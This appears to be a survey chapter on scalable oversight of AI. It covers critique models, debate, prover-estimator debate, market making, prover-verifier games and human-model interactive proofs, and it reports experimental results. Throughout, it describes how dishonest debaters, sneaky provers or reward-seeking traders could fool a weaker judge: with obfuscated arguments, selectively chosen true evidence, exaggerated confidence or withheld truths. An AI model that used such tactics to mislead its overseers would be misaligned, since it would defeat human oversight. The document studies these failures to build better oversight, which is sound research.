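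People who had only the argument were right 74% of the time, and those who also had the list were right 73% of the time. A group of ten people who worked without any AI help also got 73%. Ten people are too few for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that having an argument to check made the task easier. The list may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

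The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Confidence in wrong answers rose less than confidence in right ones, but it rose even among participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct verdict. An argument for a false conclusion can contain many true statements, and people may have treated each one they confirmed as support for the conclusion.

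Jain and colleagues found that some kinds of help are much easier to judge than others. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time when the checker was right. Those who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time. But when the checker was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. Raters who saw only search results and quotations did better than unaided raters when the checker was right (79.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. A chain of reasoning can lead readers to accept its conclusion without noticing a weak step, whereas they have to draw their own conclusion from a quotation.

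As the raters gained experience, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the checker's full reasoning, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall. A developer who tested a form of help once and then kept using it could therefore end up with worse labels than unaided people would give.

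For some questions, the overseer may have no easier judgement to make. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change. Checking a proposal might raise difficult economic questions, and checking the answers to those might require climate predictions. Even in programming, finding a fault in a program is not always easier than writing a correct one. *Confirmation bias* cites work from 2025 in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong programs for problems they could solve from scratch.

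McAleese and colleagues studied mostly short code that never spanned several files, and they did not investigate bugs spread across many lines. An overseer can check a critique that names two functions with ten minutes of reading. If the danger came from how 30 functions interact, the overseer would have to understand all 30 to tell whether the critic was right.

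## Debate

When an overseer can't confirm a flaw that a critic reports, debate lets the critic and the model that gave the answer reply to each other until their disagreement narrows to something the overseer can check. Each model earns its reward by beating the other.

### The game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) define the game in five steps:

1. Two models, here called Alice and Bob, see a question.
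2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge, normally a person, reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each model to win as often as it can.

The judge might have instructions to favour whoever "said the most useful true thing". One model can play both sides, as AlphaZero does in chess. A reward model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts, so people need to judge only some of the debates. After training, the model can answer the question and stop at step 2.

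Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, Irving and colleagues hope for three further results. The first is that in every equilibrium of the game, both models tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for details that the other has missed. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither model could do better by changing only its own. The second is that ordinary training can get close to an equilibrium and stay there, and the third is that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained without any safety measures.

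None of this follows from the rules alone. For example, both models might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. A model that went back to lying would then win for a while. Irving and colleagues know of no theory that rules out such cycles, although programs that learned Go by playing themselves did improve steadily. (Copies of one model might also cooperate instead of competing, which affects whether safety carries over from round to round.)

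### A debate about the code change

Suppose the question is whether the 40,000-line change is safe to deploy. Alice says it is, and Bob says it isn't. Bob claims that a stranger could read the customer database through the public upload form. Alice replies that the database function checks the user's permissions. Bob points out that the function skips this check when the account field is blank. Alice agrees, but says a blank field can't get that far because the form rejects it at line 212. Bob replies that line 212 only logs a warning and lets the upload continue.

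The judge can now read line 212. If the line only writes a warning, Bob wins, and if it rejects the upload, Alice wins. The judge doesn't have to confirm the earlier steps, because Alice would have challenged any false step she could disprove. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar code review, which ends with the judge checking which version of a software library is installed.

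A win for Alice is weaker evidence than a win for Bob, because when Bob wins the judge has seen a specific fault, whereas a win for Alice shows only that the accusation Bob chose was false. Her win is good evidence that the code is safe only if Bob would have found a real fault if there had been one. Irving and colleagues rely on the two sides being about equally strong, which is easy to arrange when the same model plays both, but equally strong models can miss the same faults.

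The rules also have to stop a losing debater from changing the subject. In Irving and colleagues' version, a debater who abandons a line of argument loses, and refuting a single claim by the opponent is enough to win. These rules differ from those of most human debates, and a judge may find them hard to apply. If Alice makes one moving point and one misleading point, and Bob exposes the misleading one, the judge may still want to side with Alice.

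### How debate differs from amplification

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they match the parts of the two schemes. They divide amplification into an answerer, a questioner that produces subquestions, and a checker that combines the subanswers. (In the 2018 experiments, H′ did the last two jobs.)

| Part of amplification | Counterpart in debate | What changes |
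|---|---|---|
| Answerer | One debater | It learns by winning, not by imitating the combined answers |
| Questioner | The opposing debater | It learns to defeat the answer, not to ask what a person would ask |
| Checker | The judge | It decides who won and doesn't have to construct an answer |

Debate differs from amplification most in how questions are chosen. In amplification, the questioner learns from subquestions that people have asked, so the scheme may fail if a useful subquestion is too hard for people to think of. In debate, the opposing debater can use any method to look for the most damaging question. In the chessboard problem, for instance, a debater could supply the idea about colours that the overseer might never have thought to ask for.

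Irving and colleagues illustrate the difference with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Alaska was not the best choice.

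If the judge can reliably compare any two destinations, a debate needs only two moves, however many destinations there are. Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so Alice has to start with the best. Amplification needs a tree of questions whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations. With 1,024 destinations, the overseer could ask for the best of each half and then compare the two answers. Each of those questions splits in half again, and the tree has ten levels.

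Irving and colleagues say that debate's advantage over amplification disappears if developers train amplification's questioner to expose inconsistencies in the answerer's work. Developers could also make debate more like amplification by training the debaters on statements that people have written. In debate's basic form, though, the judge gives one verdict on the whole game, while amplification provides feedback at every step.

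The full case for an answer is a tree of every relevant point and counterpoint, but a debate shows the judge only one branch. This also saves the debaters work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument people can check may be far too long for a model to write out, even when the model's own version is short. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go. A beginner can't tell whether an expert's move is good, but can count the score after two experts have played the game to the end. In theory, a judge who watches a perfectly played debate can settle questions far harder than any the judge could check alone.

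Some questions are hard to settle by following one branch of the argument. One transit plan may be better than another because of 15 small advantages, none of them decisive. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of it. They say this works perfectly when the considerations add up, but are unsure about other cases. The branch may also rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so an honest debater can lose because the judge finds the true answer implausible.

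### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe what happened when people played the game on physics problems. The dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules in response:

| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoid precise answers and steer away from weak points | Each round has a fixed format of claims and objections, and the debate continues on one of them |
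| Use a vague term, then decide later what it meant | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater from the moment it used the term |
| Make true claims that together suggest something false | The opponent can debate whether the claims really support the answer |
| Return to the same question endlessly | A debater pays part of its score to choose where the debate goes next |
| Exaggerate how certain a claim is | The score depends on the accuracy of stated probabilities, not just on who was closer |

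The last change matters because a simple win-or-lose rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. A debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98% whenever the claim turns out true, which is 98% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano found no rule that stopped the use of *obfuscated arguments*. An obfuscated argument is a long, false argument whose error neither debater can locate, even though both know that it contains one. The problem arises when all of the following are true:

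1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
2. A few wrong steps are enough to make the whole argument fail.
3. The argument is so long that checking steps at random, or following a single branch, will probably miss the wrong ones.
4. Neither debater knows which steps are wrong, so the honest debater can say only that each has a small chance of being wrong.
5. Some honest arguments are just as long and depend on just as many steps. A dishonest opponent can say the same thing about them.
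6. A debater with an honest argument can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

The judge then sees the same thing whether or not the argument is honest. One debater presents a long argument, the other insists that it contains a mistake somewhere, and every step the judge checks looks fine. In a 1,000-step argument with one wrong step, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Dishonest debaters can win if the judge trusts such arguments, but some true answers lose if the judge rejects them.

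Barnes and Christiano give the simplified example of RSA-2048, an enormous number. A quick test shows that it is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller whole numbers, but finding those numbers is far harder. A dishonest debater could pick some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to know something about the factors to know which one to attack. Here the honest debater could probably explain to the judge why finding the factors is so much harder than running the test. Barnes and Christiano think more realistic cases are harder to tell apart.

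Their recipe for such an argument is to take a false claim F, find a claim A that is equally likely to be true or false, and assert both A and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. So exactly one is wrong, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The same trick can split each claim again, using a new uncertain claim. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

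The physics debates suggest that obfuscated arguments also work in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano say they could build them for every physics question they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. An honest argument for one of the answers already had about 30 parts when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a part to decide correctly. These examples don't establish a failure rate, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

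Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. An expert may be right to feel 90% sure because of long experience, but be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check. Amplification has a similar problem, because a tree of subquestions may include some that the model can't answer. An overseer may be unable to tell that tree from a sound one without unpacking all of it.

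### Prover-estimator debate

To avoid obfuscated arguments, the rules could require debaters to write out the whole argument in a form the judge can check. Alice would then have to document how and why every line of the code change works, which removes the benefit of following one path. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead keep the single path and change who has to find the flaw.

Alice, now called the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to say which subclaim is false. He only states how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to find a probability that is wrong. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Bob wins. The game works as follows:

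1. Alice answers the question with yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches a random draw made with that probability.
2. For the current claim, Alice says whether Bob's probability, p, is too low (s = 1), about right (s = 0) or too high (s = −1). She then divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
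4. The system randomly marks each subclaim true or false according to Bob's probabilities. It then works out whether the current claim would be true (t = 1) or false (t = 0). Alice scores s × (t − p), and Bob loses the same amount.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim to be the next current claim, and the game returns to step 2. At the lowest level, the human judgement takes the place of t.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply only 0.5. If Alice has said that 0.9 is too high, she earns an average of −1 × (0.5 − 0.9) = 0.4. Bob's probabilities must therefore be consistent from one level to the next, and at the lowest level they must agree with the judge's. The scores grow at each level, so an honest Alice can recover anything she lost before Bob's errors were exposed.

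Suppose Alice uses an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can express this by giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the judge settled whichever subclaim Alice picked, and she always called Bob's estimate too low, she would gain 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and lose 0.9 in the other, so on average she would gain nothing. In the original game, Bob would have had to pick the false subclaim himself.

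Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low average score without using vastly more computation than she does. They also prove that an honest Alice can win if she can correctly answer every subquestion that comes up and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims produce only small doubts about the main claim. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the main claim has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

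Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug show it to be effective. If 40 out of 60 do, overturning ten of them would leave 30, which is not a majority. If somebody picked those ten at random from the 40, each study would have a one in four chance of being overturned, yet the main claim would certainly fail. Here ρ is 4, because 4 × ¼ = 1, and it would still be 4 if the figures were 400 out of 600. If a claim instead needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, and with 100 subclaims it would be 100.

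The claim that every function in the code change is safe is fragile in this way. To win, Alice would need overlapping evidence, such as many tests of the same behaviour, so that the conclusion would hold even if a few tests were poor. Mathematical proofs are usually fragile too, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check them separately.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability. When Bob can't tell an honest but fragile argument from an obfuscated one, the game rejects both. Rejecting an honest argument is safer than accepting an obfuscated one, but it leaves the problem unsolved for true answers that have only fragile arguments. Barnes and Christiano had already said that judges could trust robust arguments, and the new result shows how a debate could reward models for finding them.

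The number of subclaims at each level must also be small, because the computation in Bob's strategy grows exponentially with that number. Training must reach an equilibrium in which Bob has adapted to Alice's strategy. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so it shows that a good enough strategy exists but not that training would find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with language models. They corrected the main theorem after an earlier version defined stability wrongly.

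### What judges gain in experiments

The 2018 proposal included a small experiment on handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only a few pixels of each picture, and it was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels. In the debate, one side argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit named in advance. They took turns revealing six pixels in total, and couldn't lie about what a pixel showed. The honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% with random pixels to 85.2% with debate.

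When the liar didn't have to commit to a lie in advance, the honest side won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four, because the liar could change the lie to suit the pixels already revealed. In many of the games the liar won, it claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater therefore couldn't prove that a digit was not an 8 by showing a dark gap where an 8 would have a line.

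The debaters in this experiment were search programs that could see the whole image. Irving and colleagues wanted to imitate debaters who think better than the judge, but no suitable systems existed, so they used debaters who knew more. Much of the later evidence has the same limitation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews experiments in which debaters argued about a passage the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped in this setting. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on tasks where the judge had all the relevant information but was a weaker model, and found small gains or none. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) reported that training models to win debates against themselves improved the judge's accuracy.

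A hidden passage is a convenient test because a debater can settle the question by quoting the missing sentence, which the judge needs no special ability to use. A quotation won't help a judge who can already see everything and still can't work out the answer. The overseer of the code change is in this position, since all 40,000 lines are there to read.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate in this harder setting to see whether it would give more accurate labels for training, though they did not train any models on the labels. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A critic, also played by the strong model, decided whether to agree and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the strong model argued for its solution with no critic. In both set-ups,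 the strong model defended a solution it had chosen itself, so consultancy was not disadvantaged by making the model defend an answer it thought was wrong.

The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. The measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Strong model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in the judge's score with debate |
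|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

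Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected barely changed. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the learner to repeat the mistake.

The difference in problem-solving ability between critic and judge does not explain the results, because it was almost the same for the first two pairs in the table and debate helped only one of them. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling whether a solution was correct, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs with no improvement, the critic was about as accurate as the judge. Those judges also checked much less themselves once a critic was present, and tended to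 treat its opinion as evidence. Five pairs are too few to make this explanation more than a plausible hypothesis, but it gives developers something to measure before they rely on debate.

Judges who read the rebuttals did not do measurably better than judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. So these experiments are better evidence for the value of a single independent critique than for the back-and-forth that distinguishes debate. Rebuttals might still be useful in training by discouraging a critic from inventing flaws, but the study did not test this.

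In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether the models should compete. They collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In *disagreement resolution*, the models looked for the exact point on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. Much weaker models acted as judges.

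| What the judge saw | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| A debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Each model's separate argument | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| (The better model's own answer, with no judge) | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The debate result is worse than it looks because exactly one of the two models was right, so a judge choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. Reading a debate also helped judges less than reading separate arguments from the same models.

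But disagreement resolution improved accuracy largely by leaving the judge few decisions to make. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. On average, the method did slightly worse than always trusting the better model. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the truth, which excludes the danger debate is meant to address, and they say that neither method protects against fundamentally dishonest models. If the two models agreed on a falsehood, a judge who accepted nearly every agreement would probably accept it.

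The advantage also depended on the judge's strength. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the debaters, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, but did about three points worse for the stronger ones. Stronger judges may learn from opposing arguments that only confuse weaker ones.

Together, these studies suggest that debate helps only if the critic recognises mistakes better than the judge does. The judge must still be strong enough to check what the critic says, or it can only guess which side to believe. Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work Elasky and colleagues summarise, studied oversight in four games and found that it succeeded less often in all four as the supervised system became stronger relative to its overseer. A result for one judge and one pair of debaters may therefore not hold for a more capable pair, which is a serious difficulty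 for a method meant for systems beyond human ability.

### Steering a judge with true statements

A debater can mislead without saying anything false by choosing which truths to reveal. In the six-pixel version of the digit experiment, the liar showed only real pixels but still won about one game in nine by choosing misleading ones. An honest opponent is supposed to counter this by revealing better evidence.

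*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a case in which the opponent has no reason to object, because the verdict is correct. Suppose two models debate whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. The winning side could prove this with evidence about cracks, loads or rust. To also persuade the judge that neglected maintenance caused the damage, it can choose the evidence that points that way. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also form an opinion on a question that nobody debated.

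Holland and colleagues model this with a debate in which Alice reports a long series of probabilities and Bob can challenge any that is too far from the truth. Each report has a small margin for error, so Alice can push all her reports slightly up or slightly down to signal something about the side question and still win about as often. The information in the transcript grows in proportion to the number of reports and to the square of the size of the push, until the transcript completely reveals the answer. If the push is half as large, Alice needs four times as many reports to convey the same amount.

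The remedy is to let Bob challenge a pattern across reports as well as a single report. Random errors tend to cancel out over many reports, but a consistent bias does not. The smallest average error Bob can challenge shrinks with the square root of the number of reports, so checking 100 at once makes the test ten times as sensitive, but the judge has to do more work.

Holland and colleagues prove that the transcript can reveal something about the side question, but they don't show that a human judge would notice it or change their mind. Their remedy works only against a steady numerical bias in one direction. In a debate in ordinary language, there may be no correct average against which to compare a debater's choice of evidence. The overseer of the code change could hear only about faults in one team's work, correctly decide that the change is unsafe, and wrongly conclude that the other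 teams' code needs less checking next time.

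## Market making and prover-verifier games

Two other schemes replace debate's human judge with a model for much of the training. In market making, this model predicts what a person would conclude after hearing all the arguments. In prover-verifier games, the judge is a weak model that learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, while a stronger model learns to write solutions the weak model can check.

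### How market making works

Hubinger proposed the scheme in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model, here called the predictor, estimates what the overseer will think when the argument is over. Another, the trader, writes arguments that move the estimate. For a yes-or-no question, a run goes as follows:

1. The predictor gives a probability, p, that the overseer will end up answering yes.
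2. The trader adds an argument. It can consult the predictor first to see what would move p.
3. The predictor reads the argument and gives a new p.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until p stops changing or the run reaches a limit.
5. The overseer reads all the arguments and gives their own probability, p*.

At each step, the trader's reward is the size of the change in p. The predictor's reward depends on how close each of its estimates came to p*, including those it made before seeing the arguments. After training, developers discard the trader and ask the predictor their questions.

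Suppose the question is whether the 40,000-line code change is safe to deploy. Early in training, a run might look like this, with a final verdict of p* = 0.10:

| Argument just added | p | Trader earns | Distance from p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – | 0.80 |
| The database function skips its permission check when the account field is blank | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| The upload form rejects blank fields at line 212 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
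| Line 212 only logs a warning and lets the upload continue | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| The upload form will be switched off for the first week | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Nothing the trader can find moves p | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The predictor's first estimate was its least accurate. It can improve that estimate only by learning to anticipate the arguments, so that it starts near 0.10 on similar code. The false claim that line 212 rejects blank fields earned the trader 0.55 here, but would earn almost nothing from a predictor that had learned to account for the correction.

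The name comes from prediction markets, where a "yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. If a "yes" share costs 90 cents, a "no" share costs 10. Someone who knows an argument that will cut the probability of yes to 25% can buy "no" shares for 10 cents each, publish the argument and own shares worth 75 cents each. If no such opportunity is left, the price already accounts for every argument anyone could make. A stable p is therefore meant to be the view the overseer would hold after hearing everything that might change their mind.

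Hubinger tentatively thinks this verdict is probably better than the outcome of a debate, which covers only the two most convincing positions. For open questions, the predictor can give a probability for each answer the overseer might write.

### What the overseer has to be like

This reasoning assumes that the overseer reads every argument, even after making up their mind. It also assumes that a correction fully undoes the effect of the false claim it corrects, and that the order of the arguments doesn't matter much.

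A commenter called Ofer described how this could go wrong. The trader's first argument might persuade the overseer of something far from the prediction and also persuade them to stop reading. Later arguments would then have no effect, and p would be stable. Ofer added that debate seems to have the same problem.

Hubinger would discourage lies by letting the trader question a copy of itself, saved when it made an earlier argument, and inspect that copy's internal workings. Exposing a lie would move p and so earn a reward. He accepts that some false arguments might still convince people who had heard every counterargument.

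Some questions also take too long to settle. Another commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, which people still dispute after centuries of argument. If every training run stops after a fixed number of arguments, the predictor learns to predict what people think at that point, which may depend mostly on what they believed at the start. Hubinger would stop only when p had converged, but he couldn't say what the predictor would do with a question that took longer to settle than any in its training.

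### Whether the prediction settles on the truth

In the code example, the trader earned 1.94 in total because it withheld the truth about line 212. If it had disclosed everything in its first argument, p would have gone straight from 0.90 to 0.08, and the trader would have earned 0.82 for that step. A trader that maximizes only its next reward would choose this, because 0.82 is more than 0.65. A trader that maximizes its total reward over the run would instead keep the overseer's expected verdict moving back and forth.

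Hubinger therefore requires both models to be *myopic*, meaning they consider only the reward for the current step. Debate requires a looser myopia, in which a model may plan within one debate but not across several. He expects the stricter kind to be easier to verify, because inspectors would only have to detect whether a model plans ahead at all, not how far.

One critic doubted that training would lead to the truth even if it were myopic. In the critic's example, the overseer must estimate how many of a very large number of coins landed heads, but can look at only one coin at a time and counts each unseen coin as half a head. If the trader reveals one random coin per step, each reveal moves the overseer's estimate by half a head and the trader keeps earning reward, but it would earn nothing if the predictor gave the true total from the start and never changed it. Training might therefore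 favour a trader that reveals little and a predictor that forecasts the overseer's poorly informed guess.

Hubinger replied that such a trader takes account of how its own habits affect the predictor's training, so it isn't myopic in the sense he means. When the critic asked how to train a myopic trader, he suggested inspecting the models during training and said nobody knew whether this would work. His reply defends his definition, but solving most of the problem would still require an inspection method that doesn't yet exist.

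The critic also objected that the overseer has no reason to believe the trader about anything the overseer can't check. Suppose the overseer can add only two numbers at a time and the question is the sum of a long list. In a debate, the overseer can accept one side's figure for the sum of half the list because the other side would challenge a false one, but market making has no such opponent.

Hubinger's answer was to let the trader quote the predictor. If the predictor puts the first half of the list at 70 and the second half at 85, the overseer can check that the total is 155. A predictor that is right about short lists will then learn to be right about longer ones. (In theory, this greatly extends the questions that market making can settle.)

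But the overseer now relies on answers they can't check, and wrong answers can support each other. For example, the trader could justify "8 − 5 = 2" by quoting the predictor's belief that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify "2 + 5 = 8" by quoting its belief that 8 − 5 = 2. Both steps are valid algebra. In arithmetic, an overseer can prevent such circles by insisting that every argument refer to a shorter list, but it's much less clear what counts as a simpler case of "is this code safe?" Hubinger pointed out that amplification has the same problem. In debate, a debater can at least expose a circle if it is short enough to fit into the debate.

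### Experiments with market making

Researchers have hardly tested the scheme. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) presents a small program in which existing language models play both roles, without any training. Holmes does not claim to have evaluated the proposal.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 models on five sets of factual, common-sense and moral questions. A model gave an answer with a probability, a copy of it argued to change that answer as much as possible, and the first model answered again. This continued until the model had given ten answers or its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

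The Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on average over their first answers, depending on the question set. The GPT and Llama models gained about 1 to 5 points on four of the five question sets and lost about 1 point on the fifth. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Some of the gain may simply come from having another chance to think. The stopping rule was also loose, because it would count estimates of 0.41, 0.52 and 0.60 as settled even though the answer had changed from no to yes.

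Gho and colleagues trained neither model and involved no human overseer, so the predictor gave its own opinion rather than forecasting someone else's. They also assumed that both models acted in good faith. Their results give some evidence about whether models benefit from hearing objections, but very little about whether a trained predictor would learn to predict a person's considered verdict.

### Prover-verifier games

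A prover-verifier game replaces the human judge with a weaker model, the verifier, and uses problems with known answers as the source of ground truth. Anil and colleagues introduced the game in 2021. They proved that the rules, such as who moves first, affect whether the players end up with a useful way of checking answers. They also tested the game on toy problems.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models at OpenAI. They wanted solutions to be *legible*, meaning that a reader can follow them well enough to spot any errors. The prover was a large model that received an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky one should write incorrect solutions that it also accepts. Each round had three steps:

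1. The verifier trains on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and learns to give the correct one a higher score.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning in both roles. A solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average earns −1. A more convincing one earns its score if its correctness matches the role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't.
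3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

Both models start each round from their original state, so only the data carries over. The recursion is weaker than in amplification because the prover never becomes the next verifier, but each new verifier learns from earlier provers' tricks.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, which gave a fixed penalty to every solution that didn't match its role, however convincing it was. This worked worse, they suspect because the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognise mistakes.

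### Legibility and its cost

For comparison, the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it started to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors in judging them as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained prover.

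After several rounds of the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as those of the original model, and the prover solved considerably more problems than the original. But its accuracy rose only about half as much as when correctness was the sole goal. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

Solutions written for a small verifier also turned out to be clearer to humans, which surprised the researchers because people took no part in the training. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to find, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Developers could use such a prover to plant subtle errors when they train critics, as programmers did by hand for CriticGPT.

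The game's success depended on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier's initial training had used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth as much computation as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check anything. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. These limits are uncertain because the researchers had not tuned the settings for every size.

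The game's main limitation is that it needs known answers. To use it on the 40,000-line change, developers would need many other large changes that they already knew to be safe or unsafe. Otherwise, they would have to hope that a prover trained on checkable problems would stay legible on uncheckable ones. Kirchner and colleagues did not test this, because they used only one set of fairly easy problems, which their judges could have solved with a little more time.

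The legibility tax may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) train a solver only for correctness and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learns to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a weaker model can check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested this division, partly because training a model's own reasoning to look good might teach it to hide its intentions. The rewritten solution may not show how the solver found its answer, but that doesn't matter to a reader who only needs to know whether the answer is right.

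### A person questioning one model

Other follow-ups use a verifier after training, to decide whether to accept a particular answer. In Amit and colleagues' Self-Proving Models, a fixed program queries a trained model about each answer and uses the replies to decide whether to accept it. Chen and colleagues (2026) also use a single prover, with an efficient program as the verifier. The program occasionally requests a human judgement, which it treats as correct by definition.

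*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes the person the verifier and allows for human mistakes. The person chooses something to check, and the model supplies the details. Each check the answer passes adds evidence, and the person accepts the answer when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. They reject it if any check fails or if they run out of rounds.

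Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers gives a third. A shortcut using random numbers exposes a false product at least half the time. If a person carries out each check wrongly 2% of the time, a false product has at most a 0.52 probability of passing one check and about a 4% chance of passing five. A true product passes all five with a probability of at least 0.98⁵, or about 90%, provided the model always answers properly. Using ten checks reduces the chance of accepting a false product to about 0.1%, but could reduce the chance of accepting a true one to 82%.

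The guarantee holds whatever the model outputs, but only if each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. Zhang and colleagues leave such checks to be designed for each application. For the code change, with one dangerous pair among 499,500 pairs of functions, checking a random pair would expose the danger about twice in a million tries. The person would need a much better test, and the theory doesn't provide a way to find one.

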